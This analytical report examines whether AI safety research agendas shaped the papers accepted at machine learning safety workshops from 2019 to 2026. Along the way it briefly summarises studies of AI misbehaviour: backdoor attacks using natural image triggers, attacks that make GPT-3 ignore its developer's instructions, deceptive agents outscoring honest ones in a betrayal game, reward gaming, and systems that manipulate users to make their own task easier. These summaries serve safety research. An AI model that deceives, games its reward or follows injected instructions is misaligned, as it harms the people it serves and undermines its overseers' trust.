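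Joel Jang, Seonghyeon Ye and Minjoon Seo tested language models on nine standard benchmarks after rewriting the instructions to ask for the opposite, such as a wrong answer instead of a right one. Larger models did worse on these than smaller ones, across sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Even with examples in the prompt or extra training on negated instructions, models still performed far worse than humans. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that scale can bring unplanned abilities, but in these tests it made performance worse.

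Only one poster is clearly about backdoors, and it describes an attack. Yiming Li and colleagues used natural attributes of an image as the trigger, without mislabeling any training images, so that a person checking the data would notice nothing odd. The agenda had asked for backdoor detectors, but no poster presents a new one as its main result. Some of that work may have gone to the $50,000 competition on the same problem instead.

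### Alignment

Nearly half the alignment posters concern how to specify objectives, and several are theoretical. In "The Reward Hypothesis is False", Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examined the common assumption that any goal can be expressed as a single number for the system to maximise. They proved that some natural tasks, such as those where the agent should avoid risk, cannot be expressed this way, at least when the reward depends only on the present situation and action. In a second poster, they asked how wrong a theory of human behaviour can be before a system that uses it to infer people's preferences from their actions draws false conclusions.

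Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Egor Krasheninnikov and David Krueger trained GPT-3 to answer clear questions directly and to ask for clarification of vague ones. Its answers were more accurate than those of a version that could not ask for clarification.

Four posters deal with side effects:

- Charlie Griffin and colleagues, one of the winning teams, proved that the total penalty in their method depends only on the agent's final impact. An agent that moves a vase out of the way and later puts it back should therefore lose nothing. They tested the method in grid worlds, which are small simulated environments made of squares.
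- Alex Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli asked what a side-effect penalty is for. In their model, the agent acts on an imperfect objective and learns the true one later. The best it can do meanwhile is to balance the imperfect objective against its ability to carry out a range of future tasks. They also used grid worlds, two of them.
- Toryn Klassen, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and Sheila McIlraith extended the idea from broken vases to beliefs. A system can leave someone misinformed without intending to, and they described a way to avoid this in some cases.
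- John Burden, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that the size of side effects depended on how difficult the task was. They then made the agent switch to a safe policy whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which gave better combinations of performance and safety than before.

The last of these comes from the team behind the SafeLife poster at SafeAI in 2021. The team includes two SafeAI organisers, and it again used SafeLife as one of its test environments. The poster would have suited either workshop. "Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents", by Aidan Kierans, Hananel Hazan and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, would also have suited either, as it is on the same subject as Dori-Hacohen's invited talk at SafeAI that year.

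The workshop also accepted negative results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate, in which a person reads arguments for two competing answers before choosing one. Debate is meant to help people judge questions they could not settle alone. Earlier work had found no benefit from a single round of arguments, so Parrish's team added a round of replies. People reading difficult passages still did about equally well with or without the arguments. The finding covers only short debates about reading comprehension, and longer debates or other tasks might give different results. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested this kind of adversarial truth-finding as one way to catch models that game human approval, so the poster falls under proxy gaming.

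Marius Hobbhahn, Eric Landgrebe and Elizabeth Barnes surveyed roughly 1,000 workers in the United States about moral disagreements. Respondents disagreed strongly on questions such as abortion, but they generally liked the idea of settling policy through reflection, for example by democracy or a debate among well-meaning experts. They supported it even when the imagined procedure went against their own view, though support weakened when the researchers worded the questions to undermine it. The researchers took this as evidence that people might accept AI systems aligned with a process of reflection instead of one person's beliefs. The only other poster on value clarification, by Betty Hou and Brian Green, sets out a framework for asking which values to encode at the level of individuals, organisations, nations and the world.

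### The problems that drew nobody

Systemic safety made up a quarter of the headings in the call but two of the 133 posters. One is the malware review, and the other describes a game by Nikiforos Pittaras in which agents cooperate, communicate and sometimes betray each other. In early experiments deceptive agents did better than honest ones, and a classifier trained on the agents' behaviour could detect some of the betrayals.

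No poster matches the agenda's proposals for forecasting tools or systems that advise political leaders, and none presented a model that repairs insecure code or detects intruders. The alignment topics without a poster include agents that avoid seeking power, models of human wellbeing, and systems that can do moral philosophy. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave seven problems their highest score for neglectedness. By this coding, eight posters addressed those problems: three on honesty, two on value clarification, and one each on moral decisions, cyberdefence and cooperation. The list of accepted papers doesn't show whether anyone submitted work on the topics with no poster and had it rejected.

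Two posters were about safety engineering. Edgar Jatho and colleagues applied System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for tracing how accidents arise from the way a whole system operates, to the databases that many US states use to monitor prescription drugs. Several of these databases give patients a risk score based on machine learning. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners and found that safety engineering methods could make their risk assessments more structured but were hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

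Both papers would have matched several topics in SafeAI's call. They have no obvious place in the 2021 agenda, where systemic safety means using machine learning as a tool, because they use engineering methods to examine machine learning.

Five of the 13 posters that fit no area are about privacy. In one, Liam Fowl and colleagues recovered users' private text from federated learning, a form of training meant to keep each user's data on their own device. The call did not mention privacy, so the organisers seem to have applied their list of areas about as loosely as SafeAI's organisers applied theirs.

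### Who wrote them

Only two of the five organisers appear as authors in NeurIPS's list, with one poster each. Carlini co-wrote a paper on making image classifiers more robust by having them recognise the parts of an object first, and Steinhardt co-wrote the study of GPT-2 small. Organisers were therefore authors on fewer than two per cent of the posters, compared with about 11 per cent (three of 28) of the contributions at SafeAI that year.

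Other accepted posters came from invited speakers and a few productive groups. Among the speakers, Krueger co-wrote five posters and Bowman co-wrote the one on debate. It is unknown whether the organisers had asked them to submit work. Ezgi Korkmaz was the sole author of five posters, four of them on the robustness of learning agents. Abate, Skalse or both co-wrote six of the 24 alignment posters. With so few alignment posters, one group's decision to submit could change the area's share by several percentage points.

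Only one abstract, for Paul de Font-Reaulx's "Alignment as a Dynamic Process", mentions existential risk, although the organisers had set aside half the prize money for analysis of it. The paper argues that advanced systems may have aims that change as they learn. Designers would then need to guide that change, because no fixed set of aims would last. Other authors may have put their analysis of existential risk in the body of the paper or an appendix, which would let them compete for the prize with an abstract that would look normal at any machine learning workshop.

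## Other workshops built on a published taxonomy

Victoria Krakovna, one of the five organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, had helped run a similar workshop, Safe Machine Learning, at ICLR in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. About 100 people attended. The organisers based the programme on three categories of safety problem that DeepMind researchers had published the previous autumn. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) sorts the accepted papers by subject and also describes what people submitted, which is unknown for the 2022 workshop.

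### Specification, robustness and assurance

Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini set out the categories in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog. Krakovna, posting as Vika, announced it on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018). Ortega and Maini meant the categories partly as a plan for the blog, expecting later posts to fit into them.

The official page of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop describes specification as defining the system's purpose, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does before and during use. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* could fail in all three ways: its reward might encourage it to hide mess, it might behave dangerously on a factory floor, and its owner might be unable to predict or stop its actions.

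Two of the post's categories, specification and robustness, had already appeared in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). Krakovna and Ortega were among its eight authors. The paper presents small simulated environments in which an agent sees its reward but not a second score that the researchers use to judge it. The agent has a specification problem if the two scores differ, because maximising its reward is not what the designer wants, and a robustness problem if they agree but it still does badly. The test does not cover assurance, because assurance concerns what people can observe and control.

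Neither Ortega nor Maini helped to organise the workshop. ICLR (2019) named eight organisers, of whom Krakovna, Silvia Chiappa, Jonathan Uesato and Ray Jiang worked at DeepMind. The other four were at Cambridge, Oxford and ETH Zürich. So half of the organisers were using a colleague's headings, whereas most of the NeurIPS organisers in 2022 reused their own. The ICLR organisers credited the categories to "Ortega et al, 2018", but SafeAI's organisers had cited nobody.

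Chiappa and Jan Leike, also of DeepMind, divided the field under the same three headings in a 2019 ICML tutorial, *Safe Machine Learning*. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used the scheme too, and the AI Safety Landscape project had listed it among the efforts to coordinate with. These examples suggest that DeepMind's headings spread further than the four in *Unsolved Problems* had by 2022, though headings are easy to borrow.

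The call lists eleven topics under the headings, including four of the five concrete problems. Reward hacking, side effects and safe exploration appear by name, and "adaptation" covers distributional shift, but scalable oversight is missing. The organisers seem to have put problem names from 2016 under headings from 2018.

### What the ICLR workshop accepted

The workshop accepted 35 papers. Krakovna counted 14 on adversarial examples, five on long-term safety or value alignment, five on interpretability, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other kinds of robustness, two on fairness, two on verification and one on privacy.

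She did not sort them under the three headings, but her types and her summaries of the alignment papers make that fairly easy.

| Heading | Topics in the call | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking; side effects; fairness | 4: two on fairness, two on value alignment |
| Robustness | Adaptation; verification; worst-case robustness; safe exploration | 24: fourteen on adversarial examples, three on safe reinforcement learning, three on other robustness, two on verification, two from the long-term group on avoiding catastrophes while acting |
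| Assurance | Interpretability; monitoring; privacy; interruptibility | 6: five on interpretability, one on privacy |
| None | | 1: on regulation |

Robustness accounts for 69 per cent of the papers at the 2019 workshop, compared with 47 per cent at NeurIPS in 2022. The two figures are not quite comparable, because papers on learning within safety limits were counted under alignment in 2022. Counting the five such papers from 2019 the same way would lower that year's figure to 54 per cent.

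Krakovna attributed the large share of accepted papers on adversarial examples to the submissions, since half of those on near-term safety were about that subject. Adversarial examples made up 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted, or 47 per cent, so reviewing barely changed their share. "Half" is a round figure and she did not give the number of submissions, but this is still the best evidence from any of these workshops about why so many accepted papers are about robustness. The organisers had not listed attacks as a separate topic. The closest of their eleven topics was worst-case robustness, but researchers submitted the adversarial papers they had anyway.

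No accepted title mentions side effects or interruptibility. The five papers that Krakovna classed as long-term are a mixed group:

- David Krueger and colleagues studied systems that can make their own task easier. A household robot that must predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early, when the answer is more predictable. They produced this kind of behaviour in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.
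- Ryan Carey tested quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its better options and does not always take the one with the highest score, since the very highest scores may come from errors in the reward. In versions of familiar games and control tasks where the visible reward differed from the true one, the quantilising agent earned more true reward than an ordinary learning agent or one that imitated demonstrations.
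- Vanessa Kosoy designed an algorithm that hands some decisions to an outside adviser so that the agent does not fall into a trap it can't recover from. She proved that the total loss compared with the best policy grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.
- Zac Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few small simulated worlds and checked whether they avoided catastrophes in new ones. It helped to combine several models, or to train a separate component that recognised catastrophic actions and blocked them.
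- Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments should oversee a market of private regulators and require AI developers to buy regulation from one of them.

Only the first two are about specification, but the organisers scheduled one invited talk and one contributed talk for each heading, so specification had as much time on stage as robustness, with a sixth of the papers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the invited talk on value alignment, but his workshop paper, written with Marc Khoury, was on adversarial training. Uesato was the only organiser with a paper among the 35, and his paper, led by Avraham Ruderman, got the contributed talk on robustness. It described a search for situations in which trained agents perform worst, and found that they sometimes failed to reach the goal even in simple mazes.

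### From 2019 to the four areas of Unsolved Problems

Several ideas in *Unsolved Problems* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) had already come up in New Orleans. Ian Goodfellow, the invited speaker on robustness, urged researchers to look beyond attacks that make only tiny changes to an input. Panellists linked reward gaming to adversarial examples, as the paper later did. They also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for value alignment. A second panel, on research priorities, recommended work on cybersecurity, among other things.

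Some of the same people were also involved. Hendrycks and Carlini each had a paper at the workshop. The reviewers included Carlini, Steinhardt, *Concrete Problems* co-author Paul Christiano, and Xiaowei Huang of SafeAI (ICLR, 2019).

Three of the four areas in *Unsolved Problems* also resemble the DeepMind headings. Robustness has the same name, monitoring covers much of assurance, and alignment includes reward hacking and side effects, which the ICLR organisers had put under specification. The fourth area, systemic safety, is new. *Unsolved Problems* has no area for fairness or privacy, which each had a topic at ICLR, so the five privacy posters at the 2022 workshop fit none of the four areas. Hendrycks and his co-authors may have had the DeepMind scheme in mind, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, because people who divide up the same field often do so in similar ways.

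### Cooperative AI

The NeurIPS workshops on cooperative AI matched their agenda as closely as the ICLR workshop matched its own. Some of the organisers also wrote the agenda, and the published paper came out after the call.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, wanted AI researchers to study situations where several parties could all become better off but can't easily manage it. The parties may be people, machines or organisations. Dafoe and his seven co-authors, most of them at DeepMind, organised the subject around four capabilities and illustrated them with self-driving cars:

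- Understanding: a car should work out whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication: a car that spots debris should be able to warn the cars behind it quickly and precisely.
- Commitment: one car may be willing to let another cross its lane, but only if the second car can commit to moving on and not staying there.
- Institutions: a well-designed congestion charge, for example, could make drivers as a group better off.

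All four recur in the workshops' calls. The 2020 topics below are from NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* (2020), and the 2021 topics are from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021).

| Capability in the paper | Topics in the 2020 call | Topics in the 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Theory of mind and peer modelling | Human cooperation, theory of mind, peer modelling and social cognition |
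| Communication | Agent communication | Multi-agent communication |
| Commitment | Resolving commitment problems | Resolving commitment problems |
| Institutions | Agent societies, organisations and institutions; trust and reputation; markets and mechanism design | Agent societies, organisations and institutions; team formation, trust and reputation; markets, mechanism design and economic cooperation |
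| No single capability | Multi-agent learning; agent cooperation; negotiation and bargaining; team formation | Multi-agent learning; agent cooperation; negotiation and bargaining; equilibrium computation; multi-agent and human-AI coordination |

The agenda and the workshop developed alongside each other. Dafoe and colleagues had a first draft of the agenda in August 2019. A statement of the workshop's aims, which included the four capabilities, went to possible co-organisers from 4 June 2020 and appeared online on 1 September. Papers were due on 2 October and the workshop met on 12 December. The version of the agenda marked "Prepared for the NeurIPS 2020 Cooperative AI Workshop" is dated 15 December. Someone submitting a paper could have responded to the statement in September if they were quick, but probably few people outside the group's contacts had read the agenda by then.

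Four of the nine organisers, Dafoe, Thore Graepel, Kate Larson and Yoram Bachrach, were among the agenda's eight authors. Graepel and Dafoe gave a half-hour talk on it at the start of the programme, and at least seven of the eight reviewed submissions. The other five organisers included Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, and Sarit Kraus, whom Dafoe and colleagues credited with arguing in the 1990s for research on cooperation between parties with partly conflicting interests. Research on multi-agent systems was decades old by 2020, so a workshop on the subject, like one on adversarial examples, could expect plenty of papers even if nobody had written an agenda.

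The 2020 workshop accepted 26 papers, only one of which had an agenda author among its authors. None of the titles includes the phrase "cooperative AI". Five papers, including a best-paper winner, are about learning or comparing rewards, or about helping people whose goals the system has to learn. Hendrycks and colleagues would have called most of this work alignment. Three titles mention equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. "Equilibrium computation" was not on the 2020 call's list, but the organisers added it the next year, perhaps in response to such papers.

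The second workshop, in December 2021, is better evidence that others had adopted the agenda. Only one of its five organisers, Edward Hughes, had co-written the paper. NeurIPS (2021) listed the other four at Google Brain, Berkeley, Oxford and Facebook AI Research. The organisers kept all four capabilities in the workshop's stated aims and split the programme into two themes. One was how to make cooperation worthwhile when interests conflict, which Dafoe and colleagues thought needed more attention. The other was how to coordinate, including with unfamiliar partners, once everybody wants to cooperate.

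The 2021 workshop accepted at least 35 papers. One of them, "Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI", by Julian Stastny and colleagues including Dafoe, has the agenda's name in its title.

Both calls' topic lists omit the agenda's most unusual part, a section in which Dafoe and colleagues discussed the harm that better cooperation could do. Parties who cooperate well can shut others out. The skills involved can also serve coercion, because understanding a rival makes threats more effective and cooperation is often sustained by punishment. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are beneficial on the whole. They argued in part that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, as when all chess players train harder, while gains in cooperation add up. They conceded that this holds best for coercion that transfers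 wealth without destroying anything.

The September 2020 statement asked for research on exclusion, collusion and coercion, but the description on the NeurIPS page omitted this request. Authors could still submit such work because the organisers described the topics as "not an exhaustive list".

These workshops also cast some doubt on the claim that cooperation was neglected. In June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika gave cooperative AI their highest score for neglectedness, although by then the two NeurIPS workshops had accepted at least 61 papers. Much of that work was not about extreme risks, which may be why they discounted it. Another reason the 2022 safety workshop had only one poster on cooperation is that researchers on the subject had recently had their own workshop.

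### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means fitting AI systems to the values of many people who disagree. A 2024 NeurIPS workshop was about this subject, and the paper *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* came out the same year. The titles suggest that the workshop's call for papers mirrored the paper, as in the cooperation example, but there is little evidence that it did.

NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* has nine organisers and at least 43 papers but no list of topics. In one of the papers, *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that there is no single correct way to build pluralism into AI, and that treating pluralism as good everywhere contradicts pluralism itself. She also warned of "pluralistic value-washing", where a developer advertises minor variety in a system that follows one set of values. As a remedy, she proposed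 a "value card" stating what kind of pluralism a system has. If she is right, it would be hard to write a single agenda for the field.

The topics are available for the second *Pluralistic Alignment* workshop, held at ICML in Seoul in July 2026 with four of the original nine organisers. The call groups them under philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, social sciences, policy studies and applications. All but the last are academic disciplines. Under social sciences, the organisers wanted methods for reaching consensus and ways to handle values that offend some cultural groups. Sorting topics by discipline shows researchers in each department that they are welcome, which suits a workshop that wants philosophers and political scientists as well as engineers. It doesn't divide up the problem itself, so there is little sign that the organisers borrowed from any paper that does,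 and the call does not mention the *Roadmap*.

The organisers required every paper to have an author willing to review, citing a "high volume of submissions". Other groups announced workshops on the same theme that year. PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026), for a meeting at a language-processing conference in Budapest in late October, argues that disagreement among the people who label training data often reflects their backgrounds and is not just noise. PlurVA-LLM's *Call for Papers* (2026) criticises earlier research on language models' values for concentrating on general safety or on a single core value. The resemblance between these calls is weak, because they share a subject but describe it in their own words.

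### Workshops on agents and robots

The Center for AI Safety (2024), a non-profit that Hendrycks co-founded, ran a NeurIPS workshop in December 2024 on the safety of agentic AI systems, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. It accepted 34 of 51 submissions, the same two-thirds rate as SafeAI in 2020.

The Center was the organisation most likely to reuse the headings of *Unsolved Problems*, and it did so the same year in SafeBench, a competition with $250,000 in prizes for new safety tests. The four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", the last of which seems to be systemic safety under a plainer name. But the Center described its workshop only by the kind of system it covered and linked it to no agenda. A narrower subject was also the safer choice for a proposal by then, because conference chairs had often complained about broad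 ones. The drop from 133 accepted papers to 34 is weak evidence about the popularity of safety research, because the workshops were two years apart and only one was restricted to agents.

A 2026 workshop at IJCAI, the conference where AISafety used to meet, is also defined by a kind of system. The organisers of the *1st IJCAI Workshop on Safe Physical AI* (2026) wanted papers on AI that acts in the physical world, such as robots, vehicles, medical devices and autonomous weapons. Their announcement lists seven topics:

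- safe reinforcement learning and control;
- formal verification and validation;
- safe interaction between people and robots;
- planning that takes account of risk;
- moving a system from simulation to the real world with safety guarantees;
- the safety of large general-purpose models in robotics;
- monitoring and anomaly detection.

The announcement names no agenda. Verification, human-machine interaction and monitoring were on WAISE's list in 2018, and *Unsolved Problems* also includes monitoring with anomaly detection, but all of these are standard subjects in safety engineering. The seven topics include none of the distinctive phrases, such as "reward hacking" or "scalable oversight", that identified the source of SafeAI's list. Robotics researchers could easily have chosen these seven topics without reading a safety agenda.

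## Whether the accepted papers show that the agendas were taken up

To show that an agenda steered research through a workshop, someone has to establish four things:

1. An agenda paper names a problem.
2. A workshop's organisers repeat it in their call.
3. Researchers submit papers on the problem, and the organisers accept some of them.
4. Some of those researchers would have worked on something else, or in another way, if nobody had written the agenda.

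The calls and the lists of accepted papers document the first three, which can all be true even if the agenda changed nothing. The fourth, agenda uptake, depends on what would have happened without the agenda, which no list of papers records.

The call for papers for the 2022 NeurIPS workshop is almost no evidence that the agenda was taken up, because three of the five organisers were repeating their own categories. That objection doesn't apply to the accepted papers, since organisers co-wrote only two of the 133 posters, and the share of posters in each category barely changes without those two. If the agenda changed what the other authors worked on, that counts as uptake regardless of who wrote the call.

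### Work that was already under way

On the day of the safety workshop, another group held an online NeurIPS workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning. Its organisers wanted to bring together people who work on security, privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory (TSRML, 2022). The official NeurIPS page, *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, lists 87 posters, and its description of the workshop mentions neither alignment nor existential risk.

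Seven of the 87 posters were also at the safety workshop. Three are about poisoned training data and two about resisting attacks. The other two are the study of bias in face identification and a statistical study of Bayesian neural networks.

The rules made it easy to submit a paper to both workshops. The second workshop's call for papers allowed authors to submit the same work to other workshops, and its final deadline was 5 October. The ML Safety Newsletter had given 30 September as the safety workshop's deadline, so an author could submit a paper there and send it to the second workshop five days later. These seven papers suited two calls with quite different aims, so they were probably not designed for either.

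Seven posters are only five per cent of the safety workshop's total, and the other 126 may have come about differently. The overlap is good evidence that the call did not prompt these seven papers, but much weaker evidence that the agenda didn't, because the agenda had been out for a year by the deadline.

Evidence from two other workshops supports the same conclusion. SafeAI in 2022 drew many papers on safe exploration, and a 2019 ICLR workshop drew many on adversarial examples, although neither call listed the subject as a separate topic. Researchers seem to have submitted work they already had.

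### Relabelling, prizes and selection

Authors may have added safety language to finished papers. A few abstracts on the NeurIPS list are consistent with that. Juliette Decugis and colleagues compared two kinds of neural network on mathematical problems outside the range of their training data, and presented the better one as "a safer deep learning framework". Marius Hobbhahn, Tom Lieberum and David Seiler tested whether language models can tell cause from effect, and ended with implications for AI safety. Perez and Ribeiro wrote that their attacks on GPT-3 create "long-tail risks", a term from the organisers' description of the workshop.

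None of this proves that anyone relabelled anything. The safety label can also be accurate. An attack that makes a deployed language model ignore its developer's instructions is a safety problem, whoever noticed it first. The titles of the seven shared posters, which appear on both lists, allow a small direct test of relabelling. Six are identical, and the seventh has only one added word at the safety workshop, "continual", which describes the kind of learning the paper attacks. This test covers only titles, so the papers may have been adapted for a safety audience in other ways.

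The prizes for analysis of existential risk gave authors a reason to add material, such as an x-risk sheet, to a finished paper. These additions show very little about why the authors chose the problem.

The prizes did at least pay people to read arguments they might otherwise have ignored. Someone who has spent a day working out how anomaly detection might prevent a catastrophe may pick a different project next time. That would be uptake, but it would appear in their work from 2023 onwards, not in the papers they submitted for the prize.

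Organisers could also have produced a match with the agenda by favouring papers that fitted it. There is little sign of this in the 2022 list, where 13 posters fit none of the four areas. Nor did reviewing at the 2019 ICLR workshop noticeably change the share of adversarial papers. Selection explains the shortage of systemic safety papers especially poorly. Three of the organisers had just published a paper asking for such work and would hardly have rejected much of it, so probably very little was submitted.

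### Comparing the workshop with its neighbour

A category's excess share is its share of papers at the workshop minus its baseline share, the share it would be expected to have without the agenda. If the safety workshop accepted $n_c$ papers in category $c$ out of $N$, and a comparable workshop accepted $b_c$ out of $B$, then

$$E_c = \frac{n_c}{N} - \frac{b_c}{B}.$$

The trustworthy-machine-learning workshop is a convenient baseline because it took place at the same conference on the same day, and its call came out of different concerns. It is not fully independent of the safety workshop, since Bo Li helped to organise it and gave an invited talk at the safety workshop, Dorsa Sadigh spoke at both, and Dawn Song, one of the safety organisers, co-wrote a robustness paper at the trustworthy-machine-learning workshop.

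The coding rule is the same as for the safety workshop, but the baseline is rougher because NeurIPS gives only titles and authors for the 87 posters. Eighteen of the posters are about explaining what a model does, and they count as monitoring because the safety workshop's organisers had listed interpretability under monitoring.

For robustness, the calculation is

$$E = \frac{62}{133} - \frac{20}{87} = 46.6\% - 23.0\% = 23.6 \text{ points}.$$

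The last column shows the same calculation using only posters that fit one of the four areas (120 from the safety workshop and 43 from the baseline workshop).

| Area | Safety workshop | Baseline workshop | Excess share, in points | Excess among posters that fit an area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 62 (47%) | 20 (23%) | +24 | +5 |
| Monitoring | 32 (24%) | 20 (23%) | +1 | −20 |
| Alignment | 24 (18%) | 3 (3%) | +15 | +13 |
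| Systemic safety | 2 (2%) | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| None | 13 (10%) | 44 (51%) | −41 | — |

Robustness has the largest excess share, at 24 points, but this is weak evidence that the agenda was taken up, because a reasonable change in how papers are coded can reverse the sign. Half of the baseline posters fit no area, and most of those are about fairness or privacy, which the other workshop had specifically invited. Including them lowers every area's share of the baseline. Without them, the excess for robustness falls to five points. If explanation papers also don't count as monitoring, the share for robustness is more than 25 points lower at the safety workshop than at its neighbour.

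The excess for alignment is more robust. It is 15 points in the first calculation and 13 in the second, and eight or nine points without the explanation papers. Three baseline titles count as alignment, including Eden Saig and Nir Rosenfeld's "Learning to Take a Break", on users' long-term engagement, and three more could. If all six are counted, but only the 19 clear cases from the safety workshop, the excess is still seven points. The excess also does not depend on one productive group, since it is 11 points without the six posters by Abate, Skalse or both.

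The safety workshop attracted alignment papers that a neighbouring workshop did not, but this doesn't show that the agenda inspired them, because authors choose where to submit. Someone who had already finished a paper on reward functions would probably pick the workshop that named alignment in its call. Excess share includes such papers along with any research that the agenda inspired. The organisers might have received the same 24 posters if they had announced a meeting on alignment without publishing an agenda. A rise in alignment papers across whole conferences would be harder to explain by authors' choice of workshop, though it could have other causes.

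### Why robustness is a poor test

A category's share of accepted papers can show an agenda's influence only if that share would have been different without the agenda. Robustness doesn't meet this condition. Hendrycks and colleagues call it one of the "long-standing challenges", and they offer research directions to be "started or continued". Someone who kept making image classifiers harder to fool after September 2021 was doing work the agenda recommended, but would have done it anyway.

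The papers in this category can also be compared with the agenda's more specific requests. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested combining work on deliberate attacks with work on unusual events, since a model that withstands the worst attacks may also handle unusual events better. Two posters come close to this. Josue Martinez-Martinez and Olivia Brown trained models against both natural corruption and attacks, and Ming-Chang Chiu and Xuezhe Ma combined training against attacks with training for the groups of data that a model handles worst. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested defending a vehicle by comparing its cameras, because an attack may not fool them all consistently, but no abstract describes such a defence.

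Particular matches of this kind are only somewhat better evidence than a total. Hendrycks and colleagues cited earlier work for the idea of combining the two kinds of robustness, so the idea in the posters could have come from that work instead. An agenda paper also partly summarizes what its authors find promising in other people's research, and some later papers will match it simply because they judged the field well.

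Systemic safety is a much better test because few machine learning researchers were submitting such work to workshops. None of the 87 baseline titles clearly belongs to it, though one, an overview of AI governance, might on a generous reading. If that one counts, a workshop with 133 posters would have one or two on systemic safety at the same rate, even without an agenda. The safety workshop had two, both doubtful. Ten would have been hard to explain without the agenda or its organisers' recruiting.

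The result is evidence against uptake only within the first year. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about work for "the next few years", and a researcher who wanted to move from image classifiers to intrusion detection would first have had to learn a good deal of computer security. People who already knew the subject had security conferences to publish at. The call failed to bring them to a machine learning workshop, but they may still have taken up the agenda elsewhere.

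### Citations that shape a paper

A citation to the agenda would be more direct evidence, provided that the research depends on the agenda, which can be judged by imagining the citation removed. A paper that takes its problem, definition or measure of success from the agenda would no longer make sense. Nothing would change if the agenda were just one of five cited to support an opening statement that safety matters.

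Some of the 2022 abstracts cite earlier papers that shaped the research by supplying its question. Robey and others had recently proposed that a classifier need only withstand most small changes to its input, not all of them, and had shown that this made learning possible in some cases where the stricter standard did not. Vinod Raman, Unique Subedi and Ambuj Tewari asked whether it always does, and proved that it doesn't. Kevin Stangl and colleagues took a published defence against adversarial patches, found an example where its training method fails, and proposed a replacement.

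None of the 132 abstracts on the NeurIPS list names *Unsolved Problems*. Abstracts rarely contain citations, however, so the papers' reference lists would be a fairer place to look. Taking every tenth poster gives a sample of 13:

- tracking a system's exposure to risk;
- errors in models that link images and text;
- a definition of deception;
- audits of shared training;
- the attack on KataGo;
- biased datasets;
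- detecting unfamiliar images;
- readable reward functions;
- ensembles of networks;
- defences that can decline to answer;
- unbalanced datasets;
- backdoors without mislabelled images;
- two puzzles about how networks generalise.

Twelve of the 13 papers have abstracts, and eight of those abstracts justify the paper's question by pointing to a gap or weakness in earlier technical work. Francis Ward, for instance, wrote that game theory and symbolic AI had several definitions of deception but no overall theory for agents that learn. Mingtian Zhang and colleagues observed that some methods for detecting unfamiliar images worked well but had no satisfactory explanation in terms of probability. These are the usual reasons for writing a technical paper, and the researchers could have had them without any safety agenda.

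This check covers only the abstracts, so it doesn't show how many of the 13 papers cite the agenda in their main text, or whether any of those citations affected the research.

Even checking every reference list in the sample would give only a rough estimate of how many posters cited the agenda. If none of 13 randomly chosen papers cited it, the share among all the posters could still plausibly be as high as 20 per cent. If six did, the share could be anywhere from about 20 to 75 per cent. The sample also has only one poster on alignment, Akansha Kalra and Daniel Brown's on readable reward functions, and none on systemic safety, the two areas where the agenda's influence would be easiest to recognise. Checking all 26 posters in those areas would take twice as long but be more informative.

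The prizes also make citations harder to interpret. An author who filled in an x-risk sheet had an obvious reason to cite Hendrycks and Mazeika, and perhaps *Unsolved Problems* as well, in an appendix written at the end. An automated citation count would include these references to the agenda's authors but wouldn't show when they were added.

An agenda can also influence a paper that doesn't cite it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested tests that catch a language model contradicting itself, because a model that does so can't be asserting only what it believes. Harsh Raj, Domenic Rosati and Subhabrata Majumdar presented almost the same thing, a measure of whether a model gives answers with the same meaning when a question is reworded. They might have got the idea from the agenda, from a colleague who had read it, or from their own use of language models. Their abstract gives the practical reason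 that small changes in wording can produce very different answers.

### Side effects and the agenda of 2016

Side effects, a topic from the older paper, are the best candidate for agenda uptake in these workshops. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues could cite comparatively little earlier work on them. By 2022 the safety workshop had four posters on side effects, while no title at the baseline workshop mentions them.

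Some authors kept the 2016 paper's example of a cleaning robot and a vase. In the abstracts on the NeurIPS list, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain side effects with "a robot cleaner breaking a vase", and one of their two test environments is called Vase World. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith also mention a robot that breaks a vase. Researchers who had seen neither the 2016 paper nor later work based on it would be unlikely to keep choosing the same example.

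Even without *Concrete Problems*, people worried about badly specified objectives would probably have studied side effects eventually. But uptake also includes changes in the form research takes, and the form of this research can be traced to the paper: a robot with a narrow task, a penalty for disturbing its surroundings, and a long debate over what to compare the result with. The workshops probably did little more than provide a place to present the work.

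Three years after *Concrete Problems*, the ICLR organisers asked for papers on side effects by name but accepted none with the term in its title. Judging by that delay, December 2022 was too early to expect much work on the later agenda, which was published in September 2021, so the shortage of systemic safety posters is weaker evidence of failure than it first appears.

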